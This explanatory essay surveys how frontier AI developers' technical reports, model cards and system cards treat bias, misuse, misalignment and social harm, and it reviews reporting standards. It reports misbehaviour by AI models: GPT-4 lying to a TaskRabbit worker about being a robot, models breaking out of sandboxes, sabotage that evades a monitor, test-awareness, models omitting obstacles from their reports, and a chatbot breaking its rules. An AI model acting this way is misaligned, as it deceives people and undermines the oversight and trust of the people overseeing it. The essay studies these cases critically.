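# Safety and alignment in reports on frontier AI models: what they cover, what they omit, and why

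## What is a capability report, and where would safety material appear in it?

A capability report is any document in which a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) presents the abilities of a new model. The best-known developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Their most advanced products are frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. A new model usually comes with several documents, which *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) describes as some combination of benchmark results (scores on standard tests), safety evaluations, system cards and technical reports. Outsiders depend heavily on these documents because most public data on model safety comes from the developers' own testing, as iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026) notes.

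### The documents

A technical report describes, in the style of a research paper, how a developer built a model and how the model scores on tests. The researchers and engineers who did the work normally write it, mainly for other researchers and engineers. A company can put one online without a journal or conference accepting it, so review before publication is mostly up to the company.

A model card is a short structured document on a model's intended uses, test results and limits. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* as a one- or two-page record to accompany every released model. They were worried about bias, because commercial face-recognition systems had failed on darker-skinned women and the failures were discovered only after the products were in use. They therefore wanted test results broken down by group, under nine headings that run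 from "Model Details" to "Caveats and Recommendations".

Model cards were intended for readers ranging from engineers to policymakers to the people a model affects, though *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) records a concern that they suit practitioners and regulators better than the people affected. They still spread widely. *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, hosts more than two million models, most with some documentation of this sort.

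A system card is a longer document on the safety testing and safeguards of a released model or product. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), an early use of the name, presented a pilot card on how Instagram ranks the posts in a user's feed. It argued that a card for one model cannot describe a product that combines several models with other technology. OpenAI used the name for the safety document it published with GPT-4 in 2023, and this is now the usual meaning.

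System cards are now much longer than the two-page form. Those that Campsie and colleagues collected average about 30,700 words. The company is the author, and sometimes the only one named, as in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Outside bodies may test the model before release. The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, did so for Anthropic's latest models, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But testing a model is different from reviewing the card's text, and outside work can take up little of the card. In Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026), the entry on third-party assessments fills less than one page of more than 130. Researchers, policymakers and a few commentators read these cards.

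The last document, the safety framework, is a developer's published policy, not specific to any one model, that ties levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. The developer uses it to guide release decisions, and outsiders can read it to learn what to expect. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI, for example, had defined "High" biological capability as the point at which a model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. It had no definitive evidence that GPT-5's reasoning model had reached that point, but it treated the model as High as a precaution, which activated the matching safeguards. To check that decision, a reader needs both the framework, which contains the rule, and the system card, which reports how OpenAI applied it.

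### Four kinds of safety content

"Safety" in these documents covers at least four concerns, and people who disagree about whether a company "discusses safety" are often thinking of different ones.

Offensive and biased output is the oldest safety topic. A model may insult, stereotype, or treat one group worse than another. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026), a website that summarises the company's system cards, describes a test for political bias. Testers gave 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 political topics to Claude Sonnet 5.5. Both requests in a pair asked for the same thing from opposite political sides, and another Claude model graded whether the two answers matched in depth and quality.

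Misuse risk is the risk that people will use a model to do harm, such as building weapons or attacking computer systems. Developers test whether the model refuses harmful requests. For example, Anthropic ran 61 forbidden hacking-related requests ten times each on Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, and it refused 84.3% of the time. Developers also run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model could enable severe harm if it did comply. A central measure in these evaluations is uplift, which is how much better people perform a harmful task with the model than without it.

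A model is misaligned when it pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers did not intend. Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), and a model could solve most of them only by getting out. Help Net Security reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the tasks, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

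Finally, wider social harm comes from many people using AI, and includes lost jobs, dependence on machines and less trust in what people read. It can occur without a bad answer or a bad actor, so it is difficult to test for one model at a time. The election tests in Anthropic's cards come close to testing for it, but they check whether Claude answers legitimate questions about voting and refuses harmful requests, both in single exchanges and in longer conversations with a simulated user. They therefore mainly measure misuse on a socially important subject.

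Misuse and misalignment differ in who wanted the harm. A model that breaks into a server because a user told it to is being misused, while one that breaks in unasked while fixing a bug is misaligned. The two also need different remedies. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter filters that block risky requests in cybersecurity and biology. These filters limit what a malicious customer can get from the product, but they do much less about what the model might do unasked during a permitted task.

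### Two senses of "alignment"

The word "alignment" is confusing because developers use it both for a training method and for a concern about the result.

In the first use, alignment is part of post-training, the stage at which a developer further trains a model that has learned from a large mass of text to make it a good assistant. Success means that the model follows instructions, declines certain requests and keeps to a style or set of values. Anthropic uses this meaning when it writes that post-training aims at an assistant whose behaviour "aligns with" the values in its constitution (the company's statement of how Claude should behave). Further down the same page, "alignment risk" is the risk that a model behaves in ways that Anthropic did not intend. This use concerns whether the training worked, including in situations that nobody trained or tested for.

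Evidence that safety training worked does not establish that a model has no unintended aims. A refusal score measures how a model responds to prompts that testers chose. A model with an unintended aim could refuse the same prompts as a model without one, particularly if it can tell a test from ordinary use, which is now plausible. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did, and that Anthropic concedes this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. The company therefore also uses monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings.

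Even within this narrower sense, evidence about a model's inclinations needs to be separated from evidence about its abilities. The sandbox test measures inclination, or whether the model breaks the rules when doing so would help. Other tests measure ability. Anthropic tested whether its models could carry out a harmful side task during an assigned job without an automated monitor catching them. In one version, where the monitor could not see the model's written reasoning, Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time and the larger Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time. The monitor would therefore offer less protection if Opus 5.5 were inclined to sabotage its work, but the higher figure does not show that it is.

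A heading containing the word "alignment" is weak evidence that a report has alignment material, meaning passages that describe, measure or reason about misalignment. Such material is fairly new in system cards. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 that it was including a detailed alignment assessment "for the first time".

### Where each kind of content sits

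The contents list of OpenAI's safety document *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026) begins with an introduction and a chapter on data and training, followed by "Model Safety". The early entries under "Model Safety" cover the model's answers: "Safe Completions" (OpenAI's approach to training a model not to produce forbidden content), challenging prompts, users under 18, and images. The next entries cover two kinds of attack: jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, and prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model will read. Later entries cover health, mental health, and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

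"Alignment" comes after all this, with entries such as "Obeying Restrictions", "Respecting Warnings" and "Avoiding Deceptive Interactions with Users". These mostly cover what the model does while it works on a task, so they are much closer to misalignment than to training in good manners. OpenAI's cards assess catastrophic risk (mass casualties, very large economic damage or loss of human control over AI systems) separately. In the card for the newer GPT-6.2 models, this assessment is a chapter called "Preparedness Assessment", as Zvi Mowshowitz shows in his part-by-part commentary on the card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

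By contrast, the summary at the front of Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) begins with the evaluations that Anthropic's safety framework requires, on chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and alignment risk. It then covers cybersecurity, everyday safeguards and the model's conduct as an agent (a system that takes actions such as running code). Ability scores do not appear until Section 8. Anthropic's cards split alignment material between two places. The overall judgement of risk is near the front, at Section 2.4 in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (2026). Many of the behavioural tests behind that judgement, including those on honesty, are in Section 6 of the more recent cards, so someone who reads only the early chapters will see the conclusion without much of the evidence.

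A technical report normally follows the order of a research paper: the model's design, the training data, the training run, post-training, benchmark scores, and closing remarks on limitations. An author can add a chapter on misalignment, but the usual order doesn't include one. The 2019 model card had headings designed for bias, and misuse could go under "Intended Use" (which has a space for out-of-scope uses) or "Ethical Considerations", but none of its nine headings covered a model's own unintended aims.

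| Kind of content | OpenAI, GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Anthropic, recent Claude cards | Technical report, usual place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive output and bias | Safe completions, challenging prompts | Safeguards and harmlessness | Post-training, or a score among the benchmarks |
| Misuse risk | Safe completions, jailbreaks | Framework evaluations, cybersecurity, agentic safety | A passage on safety training |
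| Misalignment | Alignment | Alignment risk (Section 2), behavioural tests (Section 6) | No customary place |
| Wider social harm | Partly under health and mental health | Partly under election and influence-operation tests | Closing remarks, if anywhere |

### What silence in one document can mean

If a technical report contains nothing on misalignment, the company may have put that material in a companion document. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the launch announcement for those models, opens with better slides and spreadsheets, benchmark records and lower prices. In passages of the models' system card that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and disclosed that both models were more likely than their predecessor to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Judging OpenAI by the announcement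 alone would badly underrate what it had published.

Readers may have to consult more than one other document to find the safety material. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and supplements an earlier card. Anthropic refers readers of the Opus 5.5 card to a separate Risk Report of August 2026 for the company's view that catastrophic harm from misalignment is unlikely. The version of a card also matters. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected the summary of its Mythos 5 card, which had given alignment risk as "low" where the body of the card had "very low".

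A technical report may also have no companion document. According to Campsie and colleagues, xAI's Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, was the first Grok model to come with extensive documentation of this kind. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the adoption of model cards and system cards as uneven, and adds that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Unless a law requires publication, outsiders usually cannot tell whether a company that published nothing ran no tests or withheld the results. A fair assessment therefore covers everything a developer published about a release, since a gap in the technical report alone means little.

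If a gap remains after that search, whether the coverage is adequate and why the gap exists are separate questions. Adequacy depends on what readers need in order to judge the risk, which can be settled without knowing the authors' motives. The gap itself may exist because communications staff cut a passage, because the researchers had no interest in writing it, or because nobody had a result to report. The reason for an omission doesn't determine whether it matters. A team with nothing to hide may still leave out facts that a regulator needs, and a nervous press office may cut a paragraph that nobody would have missed.

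## What did the best-known capability papers of 2019 to 2024 say about risk?

Nearly all the developers of the best-known models of this period wrote something about risk, and they mostly measured bias and offensive output. They discussed misuse from the start, and some were discussing alignment by 2021. Tests for dangerous behaviour by the model itself came later, with GPT-4 in 2023.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

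In 2019, OpenAI released the smaller versions of GPT-2 before the full 1.5-billion-parameter model because it was worried about misuse. This precaution was part of how OpenAI released the model, so it would not show up in a count of the pages that a paper gives to safety.

The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), reported that OpenAI had been monitoring forums where people discuss misinformation, malware and computer fraud. OpenAI found a good deal of discussion about misusing language models after GPT-2's first release, which tended to coincide with press coverage. After that, it found fewer experiments and no successful deployments. State-backed groups do not usually discuss their operations in the open, so OpenAI also asked professional threat analysts, who reported no discernible change in those operations.

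Brown and colleagues concluded that low- and mid-skill actors posed no immediate threat, but that much more reliable models could change this. Their findings don't establish that the staged release worked, since criminals may have stayed away only because the models weren't much use to them yet. Brown and colleagues noted that a disinformation bot that writes nonsense 1% of the time still needs a person to check its posts.

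This analysis is part of a "Broader Impacts" section that fills about five of the paper's roughly 40 pages. Most of the rest covers bias, which the team measured. In one test, they gave GPT-3 the opening "The {occupation} was a" for 388 occupations and compared the probability that the next word would be male (such as "man") or female. The male word was more likely for 83% of the occupations. They also averaged log(P(female)/P(male)) over all the occupations, which gives zero if the model leans neither way. The average was −1.11, and −2.14 when they put "competent" before the occupation. If the logarithms are natural, male words were typically about three times as likely as female words in the first case and more than eight times as likely in the second.

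The broader impacts section of the GPT-3 paper doesn't discuss misalignment or loss of control. Unfamiliarity with these risks probably doesn't explain the omission, because Dario Amodei, who designed and led the research, had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016. Brown and colleagues did consider future misuse, and expected that researchers would eventually build models consistent and steerable enough to attract more interest from malicious actors.

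### Gopher and PaLM

DeepMind's paper on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, is the clearest counterexample to the claim that early capability papers ignored alignment. The paper, *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021), gave roughly seven of its 23 pages of main text to safety. It reported that larger models were more likely to continue a toxic prompt with toxic text, but were also better at recognising such text. The models predicted tweets in African American English less well than tweets in White-aligned English, and increasing model size did not close the gap.

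Rae and colleagues also tested a chatbot version of Gopher, made by opening each conversation with instructions to be respectful, polite and inclusive, among other things. The chatbot's toxicity did not rise with model size. But in parallel work, another team used Gopher to generate hostile questions, which led the chatbot to insult the user and recite discriminatory jokes. Occasionally the chatbot referred to the rule against a behaviour just before breaking it. Rae and colleagues reported this under toxicity, but it would also fit quite well under "Obeying Restrictions", an alignment entry in OpenAI's 2026 system cards.

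The discussion of alignment comes near the end. Rae and colleagues called the development of safe AI "a central motivation of our work". They argued that people will need to tell machines what they want in subtle cases, that machines will need to explain their behaviour, and that both require language. They then discussed three proposals for supervising advanced systems by breaking a task into pieces that a person can check more easily. In debate, AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. Iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling use AI help to extend what a human supervisor can evaluate. Rae and colleagues tested none of these on Gopher and said the experimental work so far was at an early stage.

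These proposals only work with models that can follow human reasoning, and Rae and colleagues gave this as a reason to build highly capable ones. The paper therefore discusses alignment mostly as a problem language models could help with, and much less as a problem that Gopher or a successor might itself have.

They also argued for dealing with many harms after the main training run. Developers rarely train large models from scratch, because it is expensive, so mistakes made at that stage are slow to correct. The right behaviour also depends on the use. A chatbot should avoid toxic language, while a translation system may have to preserve it to be accurate. For the same reason, Rae and colleagues thought it unclear what aligning a language model would mean without knowing its application. They conceded that whether later fixes would work was an empirical question, and that if the fixes failed,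 the mistakes would remain until someone trained the next model.

I think the argument is good when applied to toxicity but weaker when applied to misalignment, because a model that evades oversight is a problem in almost any application.

*Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* (Narang and Chowdhery, 2022) said that the paper on PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, came with a model card, a datasheet (a record of the training data) and an analysis of bias and other risks in the data and the model's output. It said that such an analysis could only outline the risks, and that judging them properly would require studying a particular use. It described guardrails against malicious use as a matter for further research.

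### Gato: a page on safety and no tests

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato, a single DeepMind network trained on 604 tasks. Gato could chat, caption images, play Atari games and stack blocks with a real robot arm. The paper's main text is 19 pages long, and most of one page discusses Gato's broader impact.

*A Generalist Agent* began with fairly near-term concerns. Users might trust a robot too much because it seems human, bad actors might exploit it, and behaviour learned in one setting, such as fighting in an arcade game, might cause harm in another. The paper then turned to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can match people across a very wide range of tasks. It said that technical AGI safety "may also become more challenging" with agents that operate in many embodiments (kinds of physical or simulated body). It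 cited Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on the problem and Stuart Russell's 2019 work on remedies, which included learning human preferences and having the agent model its own uncertainty. It added that even well-intentioned designers with technical solutions could cause harm through unforeseen circumstances or limited oversight.

This is more direct about alignment than anything in GPT-3's much longer section on impacts. But Reed and colleagues reported no safety tests in the main text, although they could have studied at least one of the worries. In one experiment, they trained versions of the model on different mixtures of data and measured how well each then learned four new tasks. Training on images and text alone made the model worse at one simulated robot task, and no earlier training helped with an Atari boxing game. The team measured only how training in one area affected scores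 in another. A similar experiment could have checked whether unwanted behaviour carried over.

The Gato paper's most concrete example of unintended model behavior is in its related work section. If two tasks look alike, Gato's own earlier actions can lead it to carry out the wrong one. Reed and colleagues reduced the problem by showing the model a successful demonstration first. They treated it as an engineering matter and did not connect it to the page on AGI safety that follows.

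The credits also suggest that safety was a small part of the project. One co-author's entry lists robotics support, numerous evaluations and having "contemplated broader ethical impact", and the acknowledgements thank another person for input on ethics and safety. By contrast, the GPT-3 paper names who carried out the threat analysis and the fairness analysis, and who edited and criticised the policy sections.

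### GPT-4: more about behaviour, less about the model

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) covers risks and mitigations in about three of the 14 pages of its main text, and it includes a long system card. It describes far more safety testing than the earlier papers but gives far less information about how OpenAI built the model.

The GPT-3 paper listed the number of layers, batch size and learning rate for eight versions of the model. For GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computation, the construction of the dataset and the training method. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", and said it planned to share further details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of transparency. Both reasons may have been sincere, but readers could not tell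 how much each one counted.

The GPT-4 Technical Report said a lot about the model's behaviour. More than 50 outside experts, including specialists in long-term alignment risks, tried to provoke harmful behaviour. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for forbidden content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, and produced toxic text 0.73% of the time on a standard set of prompts, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. In the abstract, "post-training alignment process" refers to this sort of improvement and to better factual accuracy.

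The system card covers misuse in more detail. Testers put questions about nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. This was an early, informal measure of uplift, and the testers did not try to estimate how likely anyone was to use the model for a weapon. Many of GPT-4's answers were too vague or inaccurate to use, and the testers could not get it to design new biochemical substances. In cybersecurity, outside experts found that GPT-4 could explain some software flaws but was poor at writing code to exploit them.

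The test for power-seeking was new. OpenAI reasoned that money, access and continued operation are useful for almost any goal, so a capable system might pursue them even if nobody asked it to. OpenAI gave early versions of GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources.

ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC tested whether such a system, running on a rented server with a small amount of money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself harder to stop. The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, installing another language model on a new server, and hiding traces of its activity. In the best-known example, GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for small jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA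 (a puzzle meant to keep bots out). When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker then supplied the answer.

ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at autonomous replication. The CAPTCHA exchange shows that GPT-4 could produce a lie that served its task, but it is one example, and OpenAI acknowledged choosing the card's examples to illustrate particular concerns. The replication test measured ability, so it does not show whether the model would try to copy itself or gain resources without being assigned the task.

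OpenAI acknowledged a larger limitation, which was that ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further on the tasks) and never had the version that OpenAI released. The released version could take in more text at once and was better at solving problems, and weaknesses in both areas had held the earlier versions back. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final model, with its own fine-tuning, before anyone could reach a reliable judgement, so by that standard OpenAI released GPT-4 too early for anyone to have reached one.

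Another outside group, a Microsoft team under Sébastien Bubeck, had early access to GPT-4 and used it to study the model's abilities, which Bubeck discusses with his host on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers*. In "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", the team set out to learn about the nature of GPT-4's intelligence, a different question from ARC's.

### The pattern

The table compares the four papers in which the treatment of risk changed most.

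| Paper | Main text | Space for safety | Risks named | Misalignment or loss of control? | Measurement or discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | About 40 pages | About 5 pages | Misuse, bias, energy use | Not in the impacts section | Measurements of bias; a study of misuse through forums and expert advice |
| Gopher (2021) | 23 pages | About 7 pages | Toxicity, bias, privacy | Yes, as a research problem | Measurements of toxicity and bias; discussion of alignment |
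| Gato (2022) | 19 pages | Less than 1 page | Misplaced trust, misuse, unwanted transfer of behaviour, AGI safety | Yes | Discussion only |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 14 pages, plus appendices and system card | About 3 pages, plus the system card | Twelve areas, including weapons, cybersecurity, bias and risky emergent behaviour | Yes, as power-seeking | Measurements of refusals and toxicity; expert tests of misuse; ARC's test of replication |

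Page counts are a poor guide to content. The Gato paper raised AGI safety in less than a page, while the GPT-3 paper had about five pages on risk and did not mention AGI safety. The Gopher, Gato and GPT-4 papers all raised alignment, contrary to the claim that early papers ignored it. But the papers in this table that raised alignment before GPT-4 cited other people's work on it and did not report tests of their own models.

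Bias and toxicity were measured much earlier than power-seeking, probably in part because the tools already existed. Rae and colleagues could score toxicity with an existing classifier, though they devoted a paragraph to the flaws of such classifiers, including a tendency to mark harmless mentions of some identity groups as toxic. To test for power-seeking, ARC had to assemble a program and a set of tasks, and decide what would count as success.

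The GPT-4 report's combination of more testing and less technical detail did not become standard practice either. Google published its PaLM 2 report two months later. A press summary (He, 2023) highlighted the model's ability to control toxicity with no additional overhead, the same kind of safety result sought in the Gopher paper. According to a reader's notes in the forum thread *link palm 2 technical report*, Google withheld the training data and gave no explicit parameter count. OpenAI was therefore no longer alone in withholding technical detail, and a company could do so without publishing a test like ARC's.

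### Were these models too weak to warrant more?

Critics at the time had different concerns. Rae and colleagues cited a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and others that warned about memorised training data, the cost of training, bias and toxic language. Capability papers were already beginning to measure several of these. People more worried about advanced AI objected to other things, and readers of one online forum argued over who should have written Gato's safety section.

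One could argue that the models were too weak to justify a longer discussion of risk. Reed and colleagues came close to arguing this when they described generalist models as still at the proof-of-concept stage, and expected no immediate impact on society because they weren't deploying Gato to any users. Gato was too limited for it to be worth testing whether it could copy itself to a new server. Its conversation was often superficial or wrong, and it could take in only 1,024 tokens (small units of text, image or action) at a time, which sometimes covered just a few moments of a task.

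The reply is much less convincing as a reason for brevity. Reed and colleagues ended their paper by predicting that scaling up the same basic approach could produce a useful general-purpose agent. If the results on Atari and block-stacking were worth publishing because of what a larger successor might do, the risks of that successor were relevant too. Reed and colleagues could have discussed those risks without having a capable model.

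Testing a weak model can also be useful. ARC's result was negative, but the work gave later testers a set of tasks and a baseline, and OpenAI could name the improvements that might change the result. The model that went on sale already had two of them, longer context and better problem-solving.

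## What is a report expected to say about safety?

When the GPT-3, Gopher and Gato papers came out, no law and almost no professional rules specified what they had to say about safety. Expectations have since grown from scientific custom to company promises and then to laws. The newer expectations are easier to enforce, but under some of them the most useful evidence goes to a regulator and the public gets only a summary.

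### From impact statements to extreme risks

The early exception was a rule at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, that required every paper submitted in 2020 to discuss its broader impact, including possible harms. The statement did not count toward the page limit, as *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) explains, and reviewers could refer a worrying paper to ethics reviewers.

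*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They averaged 169 words, and the longest, at 4,337 words, was in the GPT-3 paper. Authors who saw no application for their work could write that the rule did not apply, and about 10% effectively did so (25% among theory papers). Words like "positive" were more common than words like "negative", which is a crude measure of tone but fits other researchers' findings. In a survey the paper cites, most authors had spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half had spent less than one.

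In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist, which included a question on whether authors had discussed potential negative impacts. This discussion now counted toward the page limit, although the organisers allowed an extra page. Other venues adopted softer versions. CVPR, a computer vision conference, "strongly encourages" authors to discuss the consequences of their work, according to *Atomist or Holist?* (2022).

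The 2020 rule did not apply to technical reports that companies published themselves, and it let authors decide which harms mattered. The word "privacy" appeared 403 times in the statements and "safety" 202 times. "Safety" can refer to risks as different as those from a clumsy robot and a biological weapon.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) was much more specific. The team, which included researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposed combining dangerous-capability evaluations with alignment evaluations, which test whether a model is inclined to do extreme harm. They wanted developers to share the results with outsiders and use them when deciding whether to train or release a model. By this standard, a report that contains only bias scores and refusal rates is incomplete. However, no company had to follow the proposal.

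### What companies promised

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to publish a report with each significant new model, covering its safety evaluations, limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. The reports were to include evaluations of dangerous capabilities, as far as the companies could responsibly disclose them. The companies also promised to test for several dangers, including a model's ability to copy itself, which ARC had tested in GPT-4.

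These commitments applied only to generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. They cover nearly every large model released since then if the frontier is fixed at its July 2023 level, but they exclude a model slightly behind the leader if the frontier moves as companies release better models.

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. If a company could not keep the risks below those thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model. The companies also promised to disclose how they were carrying out these commitments, unless that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a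 degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They would share more detail with trusted parties such as their home governments. The commitments did not require a separate public report for each model.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of all twelve companies that had published one with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, though the team accepted that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds depended on words like "severe" without a measurable condition. This makes a system card harder to judge, because a reader cannot check whether a model crossed a threshold that the company did not clearly define.

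Neither set of promises came with a penalty. By spring 2025, some companies had still not published a report on their flagship model, as Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) note in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*

### The STREAM standard

The promises also did not specify how much detail a report should give about each test. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria, in six groups, for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. A report earns one point for satisfying a criterion and half a point for meeting a stated minimum.

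The three criteria on threat relevance connect the test to a real danger. A report should describe the capability the test measures and the threat it relates to, including the kind of attacker. It should state what score would count as strong evidence for or against a dangerous capability, and whether the company chose that score before running the test. It should also show a sample question and answer, redacted if necessary, and say whether the sample is typical. Anthropic's Claude 4 report described a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons without giving an example. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti point out that readers therefore could not tell whether the test required recalling facts or planning.

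Nine criteria concern how the test works. A report should give:

- the number of questions and, if the developer used only some of them, how it chose them;
- the answer format, the scoring method and any change from the test designer's recommendations;
- who wrote the answer key or marking scheme, and how anyone checked it;
- if people marked the answers, who they were, how they worked and how far they agreed (three criteria);
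- if a model marked the answers, which model it was, what instructions it had and whether anyone compared its marks with those of people or another model (three criteria).

A test's answer format can change the conclusion. OpenAI gave its o3 model a virology test in which each question had one correct option, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required finding all the correct options, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier format may therefore have hidden progress. SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI had not ignored it.

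The next three criteria are about elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability. A report should state which version was tested and how it differs from the released one. It should list the safeguards that were active and any attempts to get around them, and describe the prompts, tools and computing limits. Without these details, readers cannot tell whether a low score means that the model lacked the knowledge, refused to answer or needed better prompting.

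Three more criteria cover the results. A report should give suitable summary figures, usually the average and the best score, because even one dangerous answer can matter. It should also give a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs. Finally, it should report how the model performed under different conditions, such as with extra tools, or acknowledge that nobody tested this.

The five criteria on baselines give readers something to compare the score with. If people took the test, a report should describe who they were, how the company recruited them, how they scored, and what time, resources and incentives they had. If nobody did, it should explain why and offer another comparison. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed, McCaslin and Righetti added published scores from human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests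 and plausibly level on the others. One comparison was imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

The last five criteria deal with what the company concluded:

- its judgement of the risk, and how the evidence supports it;
- what evidence would have changed that judgement, and whether the company registered this in advance;
- how performance might improve over the next three to six months, or 12 to 24 months if the company releases the model's weights openly;
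- how long the relevant staff had to consider the results before release;
- any notable uncertainty or disagreement.

McCaslin and colleagues allow a company to omit hazardous details if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes that body's statement in the report. But they give no credit for facts in a companion document, because they want readers to find the evidence in one place. This rule is a sensible test of whether a report is usable, but not of how much the company disclosed overall.

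STREAM scores how fully a report describes its tests, not whether the tests were good or the model is safe. A company could run a poor test, describe it fully and earn full marks. The standard covers only chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues expect it to extend fairly easily to cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but misalignment would be harder. A virology test can compare a model with expert virologists, but no comparable group exists for a test of whether a model will deceive its developer.

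### Claims that outsiders can check, and models they cannot see

Two lines of work from 2026 address what STREAM leaves out: how strong a conclusion the evidence can support, and what happens before release.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, distinguish descriptions, such as "the model refuses 94% of these prompts", from judgements, such as "the model is safe enough to release". They argue that judgements are usually the claims outsiders can check least. They want authors to list every safety claim and assign it to one of three tiers. For a public claim, authors would release enough material for others to rerun the test. For a controlled claim, a confidential panel or approved auditors would examine the material. A claim is restricted if not even a confidential panel can see the evidence. Authors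 could include a restricted claim as background, but could not use it to support a conclusion that the model is below a danger threshold.

Each claim would also need a scope statement giving the version tested, the test environment, the components in use and the remaining uncertainty, including whether the model might have recognised the test. To put this into practice, authors would answer five questions on the NeurIPS checklist: whether the paper makes a safety claim, which tier applies, whether they have supplied the test materials, what the scope is, and whether the numbers have uncertainty estimates.

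One objection is that companies would publish elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the legitimacy of peer review, and that readers can learn something about a claim from a company's inability to share the evidence even in confidence. This reply is convincing for research papers, but companies already publish many of the most important claims themselves, in system cards. The tiers would be useful there too, though NeurIPS could not impose them.

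A report published on release day may also be late, because a company can use a model internally before releasing it. Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. During such a period, a misaligned model with access to the company's systems could tamper with safety research or its successor's training data.

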